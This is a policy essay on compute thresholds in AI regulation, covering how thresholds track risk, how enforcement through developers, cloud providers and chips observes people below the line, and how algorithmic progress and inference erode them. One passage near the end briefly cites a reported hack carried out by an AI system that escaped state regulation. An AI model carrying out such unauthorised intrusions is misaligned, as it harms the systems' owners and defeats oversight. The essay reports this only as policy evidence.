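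Compute is a crude proxy for risk. If, to use invented numbers, each of the three links between them had a strong correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be about 0.5. That is enough to separate groups of models trained with very different amounts of compute. Among general-purpose models of the same generation, one trained with 10^26 operations will nearly always be more capable than one trained with 10^23. But compute is a poor guide to individual models near the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Two models with identical training compute could therefore differ in capability by more than a tenfold difference in compute would produce, which is the gap between the European and American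 thresholds.

The correlation applies much less to specialised models than to general-purpose ones. The Institute for Law & AI's article gives the example of MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new drugs. When researchers set it to search for poisons rather than avoid them, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in less than six hours. These included known biochemical agents and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. Biological design tools generally need about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler.

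President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A training run of that size now costs between $140,000 and $205,000. A state that wants to monitor these models therefore has to set a threshold so low that a single research grant could pay for a run that crosses it, and in biology it loses much of the exemption that made the surveillance seem narrow. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for biological tools, partly because too many developers might be covered.

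Misuse of an existing model is a bigger problem for the premise, because it requires no training run. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or adapt these "open-weight" models. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, in October 2026 open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capability by only six to seven months. A criminal who downloads such a model and uses it to break into a hospital's computers may never come near any training threshold. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that published weights allow a person with moderate expertise to do without large amounts of computing power.

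Defenders can replace the premise that the grave risks come from above the threshold with the weaker claim that new dangers appear there first. Even if the person who does the harm has only a few chips, the capability came from somebody's training run, and for general-purpose models the most dangerous capabilities have tended to appear first in the largest runs. The developer of such a model also decides whether to publish its weights. Watching that developer might give the state some months' warning of what everyone else will soon be able to do. This is plausible, and it is probably the best reason to watch large training runs. But the weaker claim only justifies watching for early warning, and it gives no assurance that people below the threshold are harmless.

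### The threshold as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds would say that all this is too much to ask of a threshold, which only has to identify the models to examine first. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives compute this limited role and proposes using tests of what a model can do to trigger additional safeguards. It argues that decisions would ideally be based on estimates of risk, but that these are still too unreliable to be more than a guide.

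Heim and Koessler compare this arrangement with other kinds of regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and assesses the risk thoroughly only if it does. They add that cruder criteria should trigger lighter duties.

The reply works well for developers that a threshold covers unnecessarily. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, which are not the most likely sources of a catastrophe. European law lets a developer show that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and if it succeeds, the extra duties no longer apply. That mostly corrects the mistake for a regulator concerned about burden, but it is a less complete remedy for a loss of privacy, because the state has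 already seen whatever the developer disclosed.

Even if the threshold is only a first filter, it can still miss dangerous developers, because a model below it never reaches the second stage. A contaminant level is useful for screening only if a site below it is very probably safe, which gives an agency a reason to set the level low. The argument from exemption, however, needs a high threshold. Heim and Koessler recognise this trade-off. In mid-2024 they described a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 as a very cautious choice, which would leave a large margin of safety but cover many models that later proved harmless. A run of that size now costs roughly $1.4 million to $20 million, so a threshold there would cover many developers besides the frontier companies.

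The European Commission can partly remedy this by designating a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, so the compute threshold doesn't have to catch every dangerous model. But the Commission first has to find out that the model exists and what it can do. It may learn this from published test results or a whistleblower. To find such models systematically, it will have to start looking at developers below the threshold.

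## Who is observed when a threshold is enforced

Applying a compute threshold involves watching developers below it, because someone has to start counting a run's compute before anyone knows whether the run will cross the threshold. The argument from exemption rests on the assumption that a state can avoid this. Average-speed cameras on motorways have the same problem. They photograph every car at two points, because a car's average speed cannot be calculated until it reaches the second, and only then can the operator discard the records of drivers who kept to the limit.

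Enforcement has four stages. Someone records how much computing people use, keeps the records, searches them for totals above the threshold and reports the results to the state. A threshold limits reporting almost by definition, but it limits the other stages only if the drafters write the law that way. Otherwise, in the terms of European case law, the reporting is targeted but the recording is bulk.

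### Developers who report themselves

The laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on developers to count their own training compute. A developer can estimate its compute with one multiplication, and if the result is below the threshold, it doesn't have to tell anyone. The laws create no files on cloud companies' customers, so the state needs to watch almost nobody below the threshold.

The weakness of self-reporting is that the state hears only from developers who comply. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that self-reporting may become unreliable as developers gain more from hiding what they do. From reports alone, a regulator cannot tell a developer that conceals a large training run from one that never attempted it. This matters little for companies that sell their models to the public, but a state worried about catastrophe also wants to know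 about unknown developers.

Heim and colleagues suggest a check similar to a selective tax audit. If there were credible evidence that a developer had trained an advanced model without reporting it, the regulator would ask the developer's cloud provider to search its records for that one named customer. But the provider could not know during the training run whose records the regulator would later want, so even this light check depends on it keeping records about customers in general, although its ordinary bills might be enough.

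### Cloud providers that report their customers

Cloud providers already hold a good deal of information about their customers. Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. Providers routinely record a customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, along with the type and number of chips it rents and how long it uses them. They also monitor power consumption and traffic between machines, and some record how hard each chip is working. They design their systems so that they don't normally see a customer's code or data. A customer can give a false name but would find it very hard to falsify the number of chip-hours it used.

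A provider can use these records to work out the most compute that any one of a customer's jobs could have used, and to make a reasonable guess at whether the job was training. In 2024, a frontier training run typically kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with distinctive traffic between the machines and little to or from the internet.

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers start by listing the few hardware configurations large enough to train a frontier model efficiently. When a customer asked for one, the provider would verify the customer's identity, ask what the machines were for, and compare the answer with the pattern of use. A customer who rented eight chips would face no new questions. Of the designs that give cloud companies a role, this one comes closest to leaving people below the threshold unobserved.

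In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, proposed a much broader rule for American cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined a duty to identify foreign customers with a duty to report large training runs.

Sastry and colleagues had defended identity checks on buyers of very large amounts of computing, but the draft rule's checks had no minimum, so even a student in Lisbon renting a small server for a personal website would have had to prove their identity. A provider would have had to obtain every foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and telephone number, along with the internet address, date and time of each access to the account. For a company, the provider would also have had to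 identify anyone who controlled it or owned at least a quarter of it. The rule also covered free trials and services with no particular connection to AI, such as those that deliver web pages faster.

Providers would also have had to collect some information about Americans. BIS's introduction to the rule describes basic data collection from all prospective customers, whereas the draft regulation requires the full list only from foreign ones. Even under the draft regulation, a provider would have had to learn enough about each customer to decide whether they were American, and to use reasonable care in checking anyone who claimed to be. BIS asked for comments on whether providers should have to delete Americans' data securely, but did not propose requiring it.

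The reporting duty was far narrower, applying when a provider knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The provider would have had 15 days to give BIS the customer's details and information about the training run, including its estimated number of operations, expected dates and security. BIS named no FLOP figure and left the technical criteria to a later notice, but the reports would presumably have concerned very few customers.

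Besides identifying customers and reporting a few of them, the provider would have had to keep and search records. It would have had to keep each foreign customer's identity records for at least two years after the account closed or was last active, and describe to BIS the tools it used to detect large training runs. A provider would have counted as knowing about a run if it was aware that one was highly probable, and BIS could have inferred that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. So a cautious provider would probably have checked all its foreign customers for such runs.

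The two duties differed so much in scope because they had different purposes. The identity checks came from a January 2021 executive order about foreign hackers, who may need only one cheap server, so a compute threshold would have defeated the purpose of the checks. BIS declined to exempt small providers for much the same reason. Defenders of thresholds can fairly answer that the identity checks were never about frontier AI. But the AI reports would have drawn on the same identity files, and governments are likely to attach new duties to existing record-keeping systems when they can.

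Providers could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks. To qualify, a provider needed a programme for detecting abuse, which might include monitoring accounts for suspicious activity, and BIS would have counted voluntary cooperation with police investigations in the provider's favour. The exemption would have replaced records of customers' identities with closer attention to what they did, which customers might not have welcomed. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the industry group i2Coalition, asked BIS for a different concession, which was to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. That would have reduced the need to search, but a customer who wanted to hide a training run could have certified falsely.

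The rule appears not to have been enacted. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025.

### Chips that keep their own logs

A state could also use the chips themselves to record training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that specialised AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights. The state would track the chips from the factory onward so that nobody could quietly assemble a large number of unregistered ones.

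Shavit's scheme would exempt consumer devices, and he designed it to keep developers' models and data confidential. But it could hardly limit recording to the largest owners of AI chips. In a training run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s, each chip works for about a month, and an H100 in a university laboratory does the same amount of arithmetic in a busy month. An inspector therefore can't tell whether a chip belongs to a huge run or a small one without comparing the logs of many chips.

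The university's machines would store snapshots of its work, and its chips would be listed in the register, even if no inspector ever visited. This scheme might still intrude less than the American cloud proposal, since the logs could stay with the owner until someone had a reason to read them. It would also cover developers who own their data centres, whom a rule about cloud customers can miss.

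### The chip rule of November 2026

An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 does require some knowledge of who uses computing power. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop foreign companies from getting around restrictions on buying chips by using data centres in third countries. Before the rule, companies could largely do this. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export.

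An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the cutoff as 12 million units of "total processing performance", either at one data centre or across several that operate as a unit. The rule also covers transfers and changes of use after the chips arrive.

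Total processing performance measures a chip's speed by multiplying its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the cutoff corresponds to roughly 750 of them. At a realistic speed, those chips would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The cutoff is a threshold on computing capacity, like the one for computing clusters in Executive Order 14110, and it is far below the capacity that a frontier developer uses.

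The licence requirement depends on where customers and their parent companies are based and how much capacity they get, not on what they run. The cutoff appears to apply to the combined capacity of all such customers of a data centre, in which case 800 small Chinese firms renting one H100 each would exceed it. To calculate this total, an operator has to find out where every corporate customer's ultimate parent is based, including the many with parents in countries such as Norway or Brazil. Morrison Foerster advises operators and cloud providers to review their customer checks.

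An independent data centre with fewer than about 750 H100s can't exceed the cutoff, so this rule gives it no reason to ask its customers anything. In a larger one, the cutoff limits who needs a licence but not whose ownership the operator has to check. This check is only mildly intrusive, since a company's headquarters is seldom a secret. A separate rule that BIS issued in January 2026 goes further by requiring applicants for certain chip-export licences to give the government a list of remote users based in, or with an ultimate parent based in, eight places including China, Russia and Iran. The sentence that imposes this duty sets no minimum amount of use.

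### A provider with 100,000 customers

The number of people a search affects depends heavily on where it starts. A cloud provider might have 100,000 customers, five of whom train models above 10^26 operations, and use software to flag customers above that threshold from their patterns of use. Suppose the software flags all five but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other customers.

If the provider runs the software on all its customers, the software will flag the five above the threshold and about 1,000 others (1 per cent of 99,995), so only one flagged customer in 201 will be above the threshold. The rest may have to explain their work to the provider or a regulator because of a mistake. With an error rate of 5 per cent, about 5,000 customers would be wrongly flagged. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that sorted AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy, but mostly in tests where the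 researchers had run the workloads themselves. They warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high where the provider reports to a regulator.

The provider can do much better by looking at chip-hours first. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours at a realistic speed, but only about 28 million if the chips run at their peak. To be sure of missing nobody, the provider should use the lower figure. Any customer below it can't have crossed the line on this provider's machines using the usual 16-bit numbers. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a very cautious provider would halve the figure. Suppose that 20 customers remain above the cutoff, including the five.

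| | Software checks everyone | Chip-hours first, then software |
|---|---|---|
| Customers whose use the provider meters | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Customers whose patterns of use the software examines | 100,000 | 20 |
| Customers above the line whom it flags | 5 | 5 |
| Customers below the line whom it wrongly flags | About 1,000 | 0.15 on average |

With only 15 customers left who could be wrongly flagged, the chance that the software flags any of them is about one in seven. The first step also needs almost no new surveillance. At $2 an hour, 28 million chip-hours cost $56 million, and the provider's sales staff will know every customer who spends that much. The main exception is a developer that splits its work between providers, because no single provider's bills would show its total spending.

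The method works less well for a low threshold. At 10^23 operations, the safe figure falls to 28,000 chip-hours, or about three chips running all year. If 5,000 of the 100,000 customers used that much, the software would have to examine all 5,000 and would wrongly flag about 50 of them.

Chip-hours alone can show that a customer stayed below the threshold, but not that it trained a model above it. A company could reach 28 million chip-hours by running a chatbot on 3,200 chips all year, without training anything, or by training a hundred small models. Metering doesn't reveal which of these happened, what data the customer used or what the model can do, but it does reveal how much the customer spends and when it is busy, which might be useful to a competitor.

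To learn more, the provider has to examine the traffic between machines or the activity of individual chips. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some of this information could expose details of the customer's data. In the example, the provider would examine only 20 customers this closely.

### Staff and users above the line

Close monitoring of a developer above the threshold can also produce records about its staff and users. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes in detail what such records might contain. It proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their computing power between research, serving customers and other uses, and that an independent auditor check the figures.

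To produce the figures, a company would log every job it ran. For research jobs, the log that Larsen and Dean describe would record the owner, time, chip type, code and datasets. For each use of a finished model, by staff or outside customers, it would record an account identifier, the model, the time and the amount of text processed. It would also include a transcript, unless the company had agreed not to keep the customer's data.

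The public would see only the totals, an account of the methods and likely errors, and short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects. But the underlying logs could cover far more people than a cloud provider's customer list. If five developers had 50 million users each, their logs would cover up to 250 million people, compared with 100,000 customers in the example above. Many of those people may have discussed an illness or a divorce with a chatbot, so their transcripts would be more sensitive than a bill for chip-hours.

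Enforcing a threshold on training compute requires, in principle, only the amount of compute used in each training run. Customer records help to verify that number, because a company could conceal a training run by describing it as customer service. An auditor can test that description by checking whether the computing served real customers. Account codes and samples might be enough for this, without names or complete transcripts, but the state will want more detail the less it trusts the developer.

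Heim and colleagues think confidentiality is easier to manage at the frontier because the large workloads belong to companies, and data-protection law mainly protects individuals. This is a good argument about a company's total chip-hours, but it doesn't apply to logs of which researcher ran which experiment and when, or of what a user typed. An employer may have good reasons to keep the experiment logs, but an employee could reasonably object to the government having them too.

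### Records that exist anyway

Defenders of compute monitoring can reply that cloud companies already have to count chip-hours to bill their customers. According to Heim and colleagues, providers also use their records to prevent fraud, maintain their services and market new ones, and they share some with outside marketing firms. Defenders can argue that a customer who accepts all this loses little if the provider also checks whether the customer's total compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

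The reply is convincing about recording itself, since a law that used only existing billing records would add no new observation at the first stage. BIS made a similar point when it wrote that many providers already collected the identity data it wanted. But companies and others commenting on an earlier notice had told BIS that providers collected no uniform set of data and normally required only an email address and a means of payment. The draft rule would have required providers to collect considerably more.

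Access by the state also changes what the records are for. Phone companies had their own uses for call records too, but the Court of Justice still treats a legal duty to keep them as an intrusion. A company that keeps records for billing can delete them once it no longer needs them for its accounts or for disputes. BIS chose its two-year period so that law enforcement could get the information later, and most invoices don't require a log of every access to an account. Errors also have different consequences, since a customer can get a refund for a wrong bill but may face an investigation or lose access to the machines because of a wrong report.

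Once the records are available for one official purpose, governments may find others. Heim and colleagues themselves suggest using them to measure environmental impact and to guide policy on access to computing power. They recommend studying such trends with aggregated, anonymous figures, which would protect customers reasonably well. But a compute threshold does not limit these uses, because they concern everyone who rents a server.

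## How a fixed threshold comes to cover different developers over time

Three processes gradually change whom a fixed compute threshold covers and how well it tracks danger ("threshold erosion"). First, developers spend more on training, so more models cross the threshold. Second, chips become cheaper, so smaller organisations can afford to cross it. Both widen the monitored group without any vote to change the rule, much as inflation widened the American rule on $10,000 cash transactions. Third, better methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less training compute, so dangerous capabilities appear below the threshold, which removes the reason for monitoring only the developers above it.

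### Larger budgets

The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A developer whose training runs are a tenth the size of the leader's and grow at the same pace will reach the leader's present level in about 17 months.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would cross fixed thresholds by the end of 2028. They started from the total compute used for AI, which past data on training suggested was growing 6.3-fold a year and another forecaster's analysis suggested was growing 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which comes to about 4.1-fold. They assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and running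 finished models.

They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90 per cent of training compute. The largest model's share matters a lot, because a model that uses half the year's training compute leaves room for only one other of its size. Past shares varied widely, so they drew this share at random from between roughly 5 and 50 per cent, favouring low values because they expected more developers to work at the frontier. They ran the simulation 1,000 times.

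| By the end of | Models above 10^25: median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning ran the model for 2020 to 2023, its 90 per cent intervals contained every actual count. They had fitted the model to those same years, however, so later counts are a better test. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025 fits the forecast well. The fit is poor above 10^26, where the forecast is at least 12 models by the end of 2026 but CSIS could name only three in May of that year. Secrecy explains part of the gap, but developers may also have done fewer very large training runs than the forecast assumed because they found cheaper ways to improve their models.

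The forecast counts models, but the argument from exemption is about developers and the people in their records. Epoch AI's 33 models came from 12 developers. At that ratio, 165 models would come from 60 developers and 81 models from about 30. Both developer counts are probably too high, because established developers keep releasing new models. Other errors lower the counts. The forecast relies on a database of notable models, which misses obscure ones, and it leaves out companies that modify another developer's model and may acquire duties by doing so.

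Larger training budgets still leave nearly everyone exempt. Sixty covered developers would be 0.006 per cent of a million cloud customers. When a company that the law already covers trains another large model, the state gets more paperwork but hardly any new people to watch. Kumar and Manning worry more that regulators may not have the staff to supervise so many models.

### Cheaper chips

As computing gets cheaper, smaller organisations can cross a fixed threshold. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $205 million at late-2026 prices. If the cost of computing halves every two years, in line with Moore's law (the traditional rule of thumb for progress in chips), the same run will cost $20.5 million in 2033 and about $2 million in 2040. A well-funded start-up could then cross the American threshold of 10^26 in 2033, and a university with a large grant could cross it in 2040. The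 university could cross the European threshold of 10^25 in 2033.

Rental prices don't fall so smoothly, but they have recently fallen at close to this pace. Sastry and colleagues' 2024 paper implied a cost of about $520 million for 10^26 operations, two and a half times the present figure.

With a threshold of 10^26, the exemption for universities and small firms looks safe from falling chip prices for about a decade, and the exemption for start-ups for somewhat less time. Neither exemption is permanent, so a legislature that promised in 2025 to spare smaller companies would eventually have to amend the statute to keep its promise.

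### Better algorithms

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why training a model of a given ability takes less hardware each year. A dollar buys more operations, and each operation achieves more because of algorithmic progress, which includes better model designs, training procedures and uses of data. Algorithmic progress matters more for a threshold in FLOP, because the threshold counts operations regardless of their price.

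The best-known estimate dates from 2024, when Anson Ho and others put algorithmic progress in language models at about threefold a year. The compute needed for a given performance would then halve about every eight months. To fall tenfold, it has to halve log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 times:

8 months × 3.32 ≈ 27 months

A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 after 27 months and 10^24 after 53. At that rate, a model trained just below the American threshold 27 months from now would match a model trained today with about ten times as much compute.

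The estimate by Ho and others implied a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency over a decade. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual innovations and could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold, which means the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every ten months.

| | Gain over ten years | Halving time | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
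| Algorithms, 2024 estimate | 22,000-fold | About 8 months | About 27 months |
| Algorithms, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 3,360-fold | About 10 months | About 34 months |
| Chips, at the pace of Moore's law | 32-fold | 24 months | About 80 months |

The difference between the two estimates matters for a developer trying to match Grok 3, which xAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.6×10^26 operations. If the compute required halves every eight months, a developer could match it in December 2026, about 22 months after its release, with about 7×10^25 operations and stay below the American threshold. If it halves every ten months, the developer would need about 10^26, almost exactly the threshold.

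A ten-year average also hides how unevenly the gains arrived. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 72 per cent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing LSTMs, networks that process text one word after another, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from the discovery that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Because two discoveries produced most of the gain, a regulator can't assume a steady rate. The next one could make a threshold outdated within months, or it might not come for years.

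The gains also depend on scale. For training runs of only 10^16 operations, the same decade of progress may have been worth 20-fold. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design improves efficiency by a tenth in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. If recent innovations follow the same pattern, a laboratory working at 10^23 is catching up at less than the headline rates. This somewhat supports the premise that the grave risks lie above the threshold. The support is weaker for a threshold of 10^25, which is so close to the frontier that most of the gains probably apply there too.

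Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI progress has sped up, but it doesn't show how much faster algorithms are improving. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly each predicted unseen material after the first and usually largest stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. But loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If that's right, much of the acceleration came from a delayed increase in scale and is weak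 evidence of how fast the compute needed for a given capability will fall.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers train a model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the behaviour that scores well is strengthened. This stage can greatly improve how well the model performs tasks without changing how well the underlying model predicts text, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

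OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, which combines many tests into one number. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports these scores and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compute such an index even when models have taken different tests. The test conditions varied, so a gap of two or three points would mean little, but the gaps between these models are much larger.

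Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between those releases came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

A law can also count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but that compute has lately added more capability per operation than pretraining did, which makes a fixed threshold less effective. This weakens one of Heim and Koessler's arguments for thresholds, that a developer who cuts compute to escape a rule will end up with a weaker model. A developer that moves compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning might stay under the threshold without losing any capability.

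### Compute at run time

Running a trained model (inference) also takes computing power. A model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, but neither adds to its training compute.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that existing thresholds ignore inference. The EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110, the British code of practice on frontier AI, and the definitions of a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois all refer only to training. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the true saving surely varies with the task.

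Such effort costs little for anyone with a single important goal. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 operations. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a thousand attempts at one problem, each 100,000 tokens long, would take 2×10^11 × 10^8 = 2×10^19 operations, a fifty-thousandth of the training compute. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, that is 14 chip-hours, or about $41. Chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training, but even ten times that sum is only about $410.

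Someone who uses a model to make a thousand attempts at a task still has to recognise the good one. This is easy when the attempts are programs for breaking into a computer system, since each either works or doesn't, but much harder when they are designs for a pathogen, which somebody would have to make and test. Heavy use of inference therefore probably makes a threshold less effective sooner for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

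Training compute triggers the existing duties, but some of them cover a model's use, so Ansari goes too far in concluding that no existing regime attaches an obligation to inference. A developer above the European threshold must report serious incidents, most of which will happen while somebody is running the model. The gap is in models that never reach the threshold, whose developers have none of these duties however much compute people use to run them.

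Two other developments make capability depend less on the training run. Developers and users can add software ("scaffolding") that gives a modest model tools, a memory and a way to act over many steps. They can also compress capable models to run on consumer hardware, where no cloud company sees them.

A state could try to close the gap by monitoring inference as well, but that would undo much of the exemption. Large training runs come from a few identifiable customers who rent machines for weeks, whereas inference consists of enormous numbers of small requests, many sent automatically by other programs. Ansari acknowledges that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs doesn't. Finding the few dangerous requests would require examining everyone's, which would be close to what European case law calls general and indiscriminate collection.

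### The Anthropic disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. He said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. These figures include reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms as well as more compute.

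The disclosure is important because developers seldom publish such figures, and because Anthropic is one of the companies that a 10^26 threshold was meant to cover. But McCandlish named no models and gave no totals. "Most" could mean just over half or all but one, and "considerably less" could mean 5×10^25 or 5×10^24. The disclosure therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic's most capable models are above the threshold.

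The forum member Vladimir Nesov judged that Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 FLOP in training, as did Opus 5.5, while several earlier versions of Opus probably used less. He estimates 3×10^26 for Fable 5.0, below the 5×10^26 that Epoch AI gives for Grok 4. These are educated guesses and should be treated with caution, since Nesov had earlier put the initial training of Opus 4 models at 3×10^26 and had to revise the estimate downwards. He also guesses that methods new in 2026 reduce the compute needed by about a factor of three, which would be close to the 2024 estimate for a typical year.

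If Anthropic has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations, it's a frontier developer under the state laws. But those laws classify each model by its own compute. Duties that apply to each new frontier model, such as California's transparency report, therefore wouldn't cover the company's models below the threshold, which would be most of its releases.

McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, had reported in September that SB 53 didn't cover a hack by OpenAI's AI. A law may not cover an incident for other reasons, such as a narrow definition of what developers must report, so the compute figures are better evidence about the threshold than either case.

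All this undermines the argument from exemption, especially its premise that the grave risks come from models above the threshold. It also undermines the weaker claim that new dangers appear there first, because some Claude models below 10^26 operations advanced the frontier. The weaker claim probably still holds for the single most capable model at any time. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, others may still need more than 10^26 operations to match the same models, and the threshold has become a worse guide to some developers than to others. Anthropic can't check this because it doesn't see its competitors' figures.

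### Hooker's critique and the case for moving the line

Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 essay that compute thresholds were short-sighted because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and kept changing. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes this case to policymakers. Better data, new designs and work after the main training run all improve a model without a matching increase in compute. A model's danger also depends on other factors, including what its training data contained and where people use it. A fixed threshold would therefore burden harmless models above it, miss capable ones below it, and tempt developers to game it.

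One of the primer's examples is Falcon 180B, a 180-billion-parameter model that the much smaller Llama-3 8B outperformed. Comparing the models by size exaggerates the point, because a compute threshold is measured in operations, not parameters. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion, so by the usual formula the models took about 3.8×10^24 and 7×10^23 operations. Falcon was over twenty times as large but took only about five times as much compute. A newer model doing better with a fifth of the compute is still good evidence for Hooker's argument, and the improvement is roughly what a year or so of algorithmic progress plus better data would produce.

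Cohere was less accurate about the near future. It objected that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds in force, so regulators would overlook present risks. The data Kumar and Manning used show four models above 10^25 by the end of 2023, and the number had reached the thirties by mid-2025. Hooker's central prediction, that capable models would increasingly appear below the threshold, has proved much more accurate.

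Defenders of thresholds reply that a government can update the number. Kumar and Manning note that the EU's AI Office can raise or lower its threshold, and Cohere itself recommended "dynamic rather than static thresholds". Updating answers the objection that any particular number will go out of date. It also fits the European rule that targeted retention must be temporary and renewable.

No single change to the threshold can offset larger budgets, cheaper chips and better methods, because the first two call for raising it and the third for lowering it. Larger budgets and cheaper chips bring more developers above the threshold. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028, a threshold of 10^27 would cover 27 models, compared with 81 at 10^26. Better methods make dangerous capabilities possible below the threshold. Anthropic has proposed a cut from 10^26 to 10^25, which would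 offset about 27 months of algorithmic progress at the 2024 rate, after which the legislature would face the same choice again. The cut would also increase the number of models covered in 2028 from 81 to 165.

A government that kept lowering the threshold to track a fixed level of danger would quickly extend surveillance to smaller developers. If the compute needed halves every eight months and the price of compute halves every two years, the cost of training a model of given ability halves every six months. A capability that costs $205 million to train now would cost about $2 million after 40 months, or after four years on the slower estimate of algorithmic progress. By then, a threshold low enough to cover that capability would also cover universities and mid-sized firms. A threshold that rose with the largest training runs would avoid this, but it would no longer cover capabilities that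 had alarmed the legislature a few years earlier.

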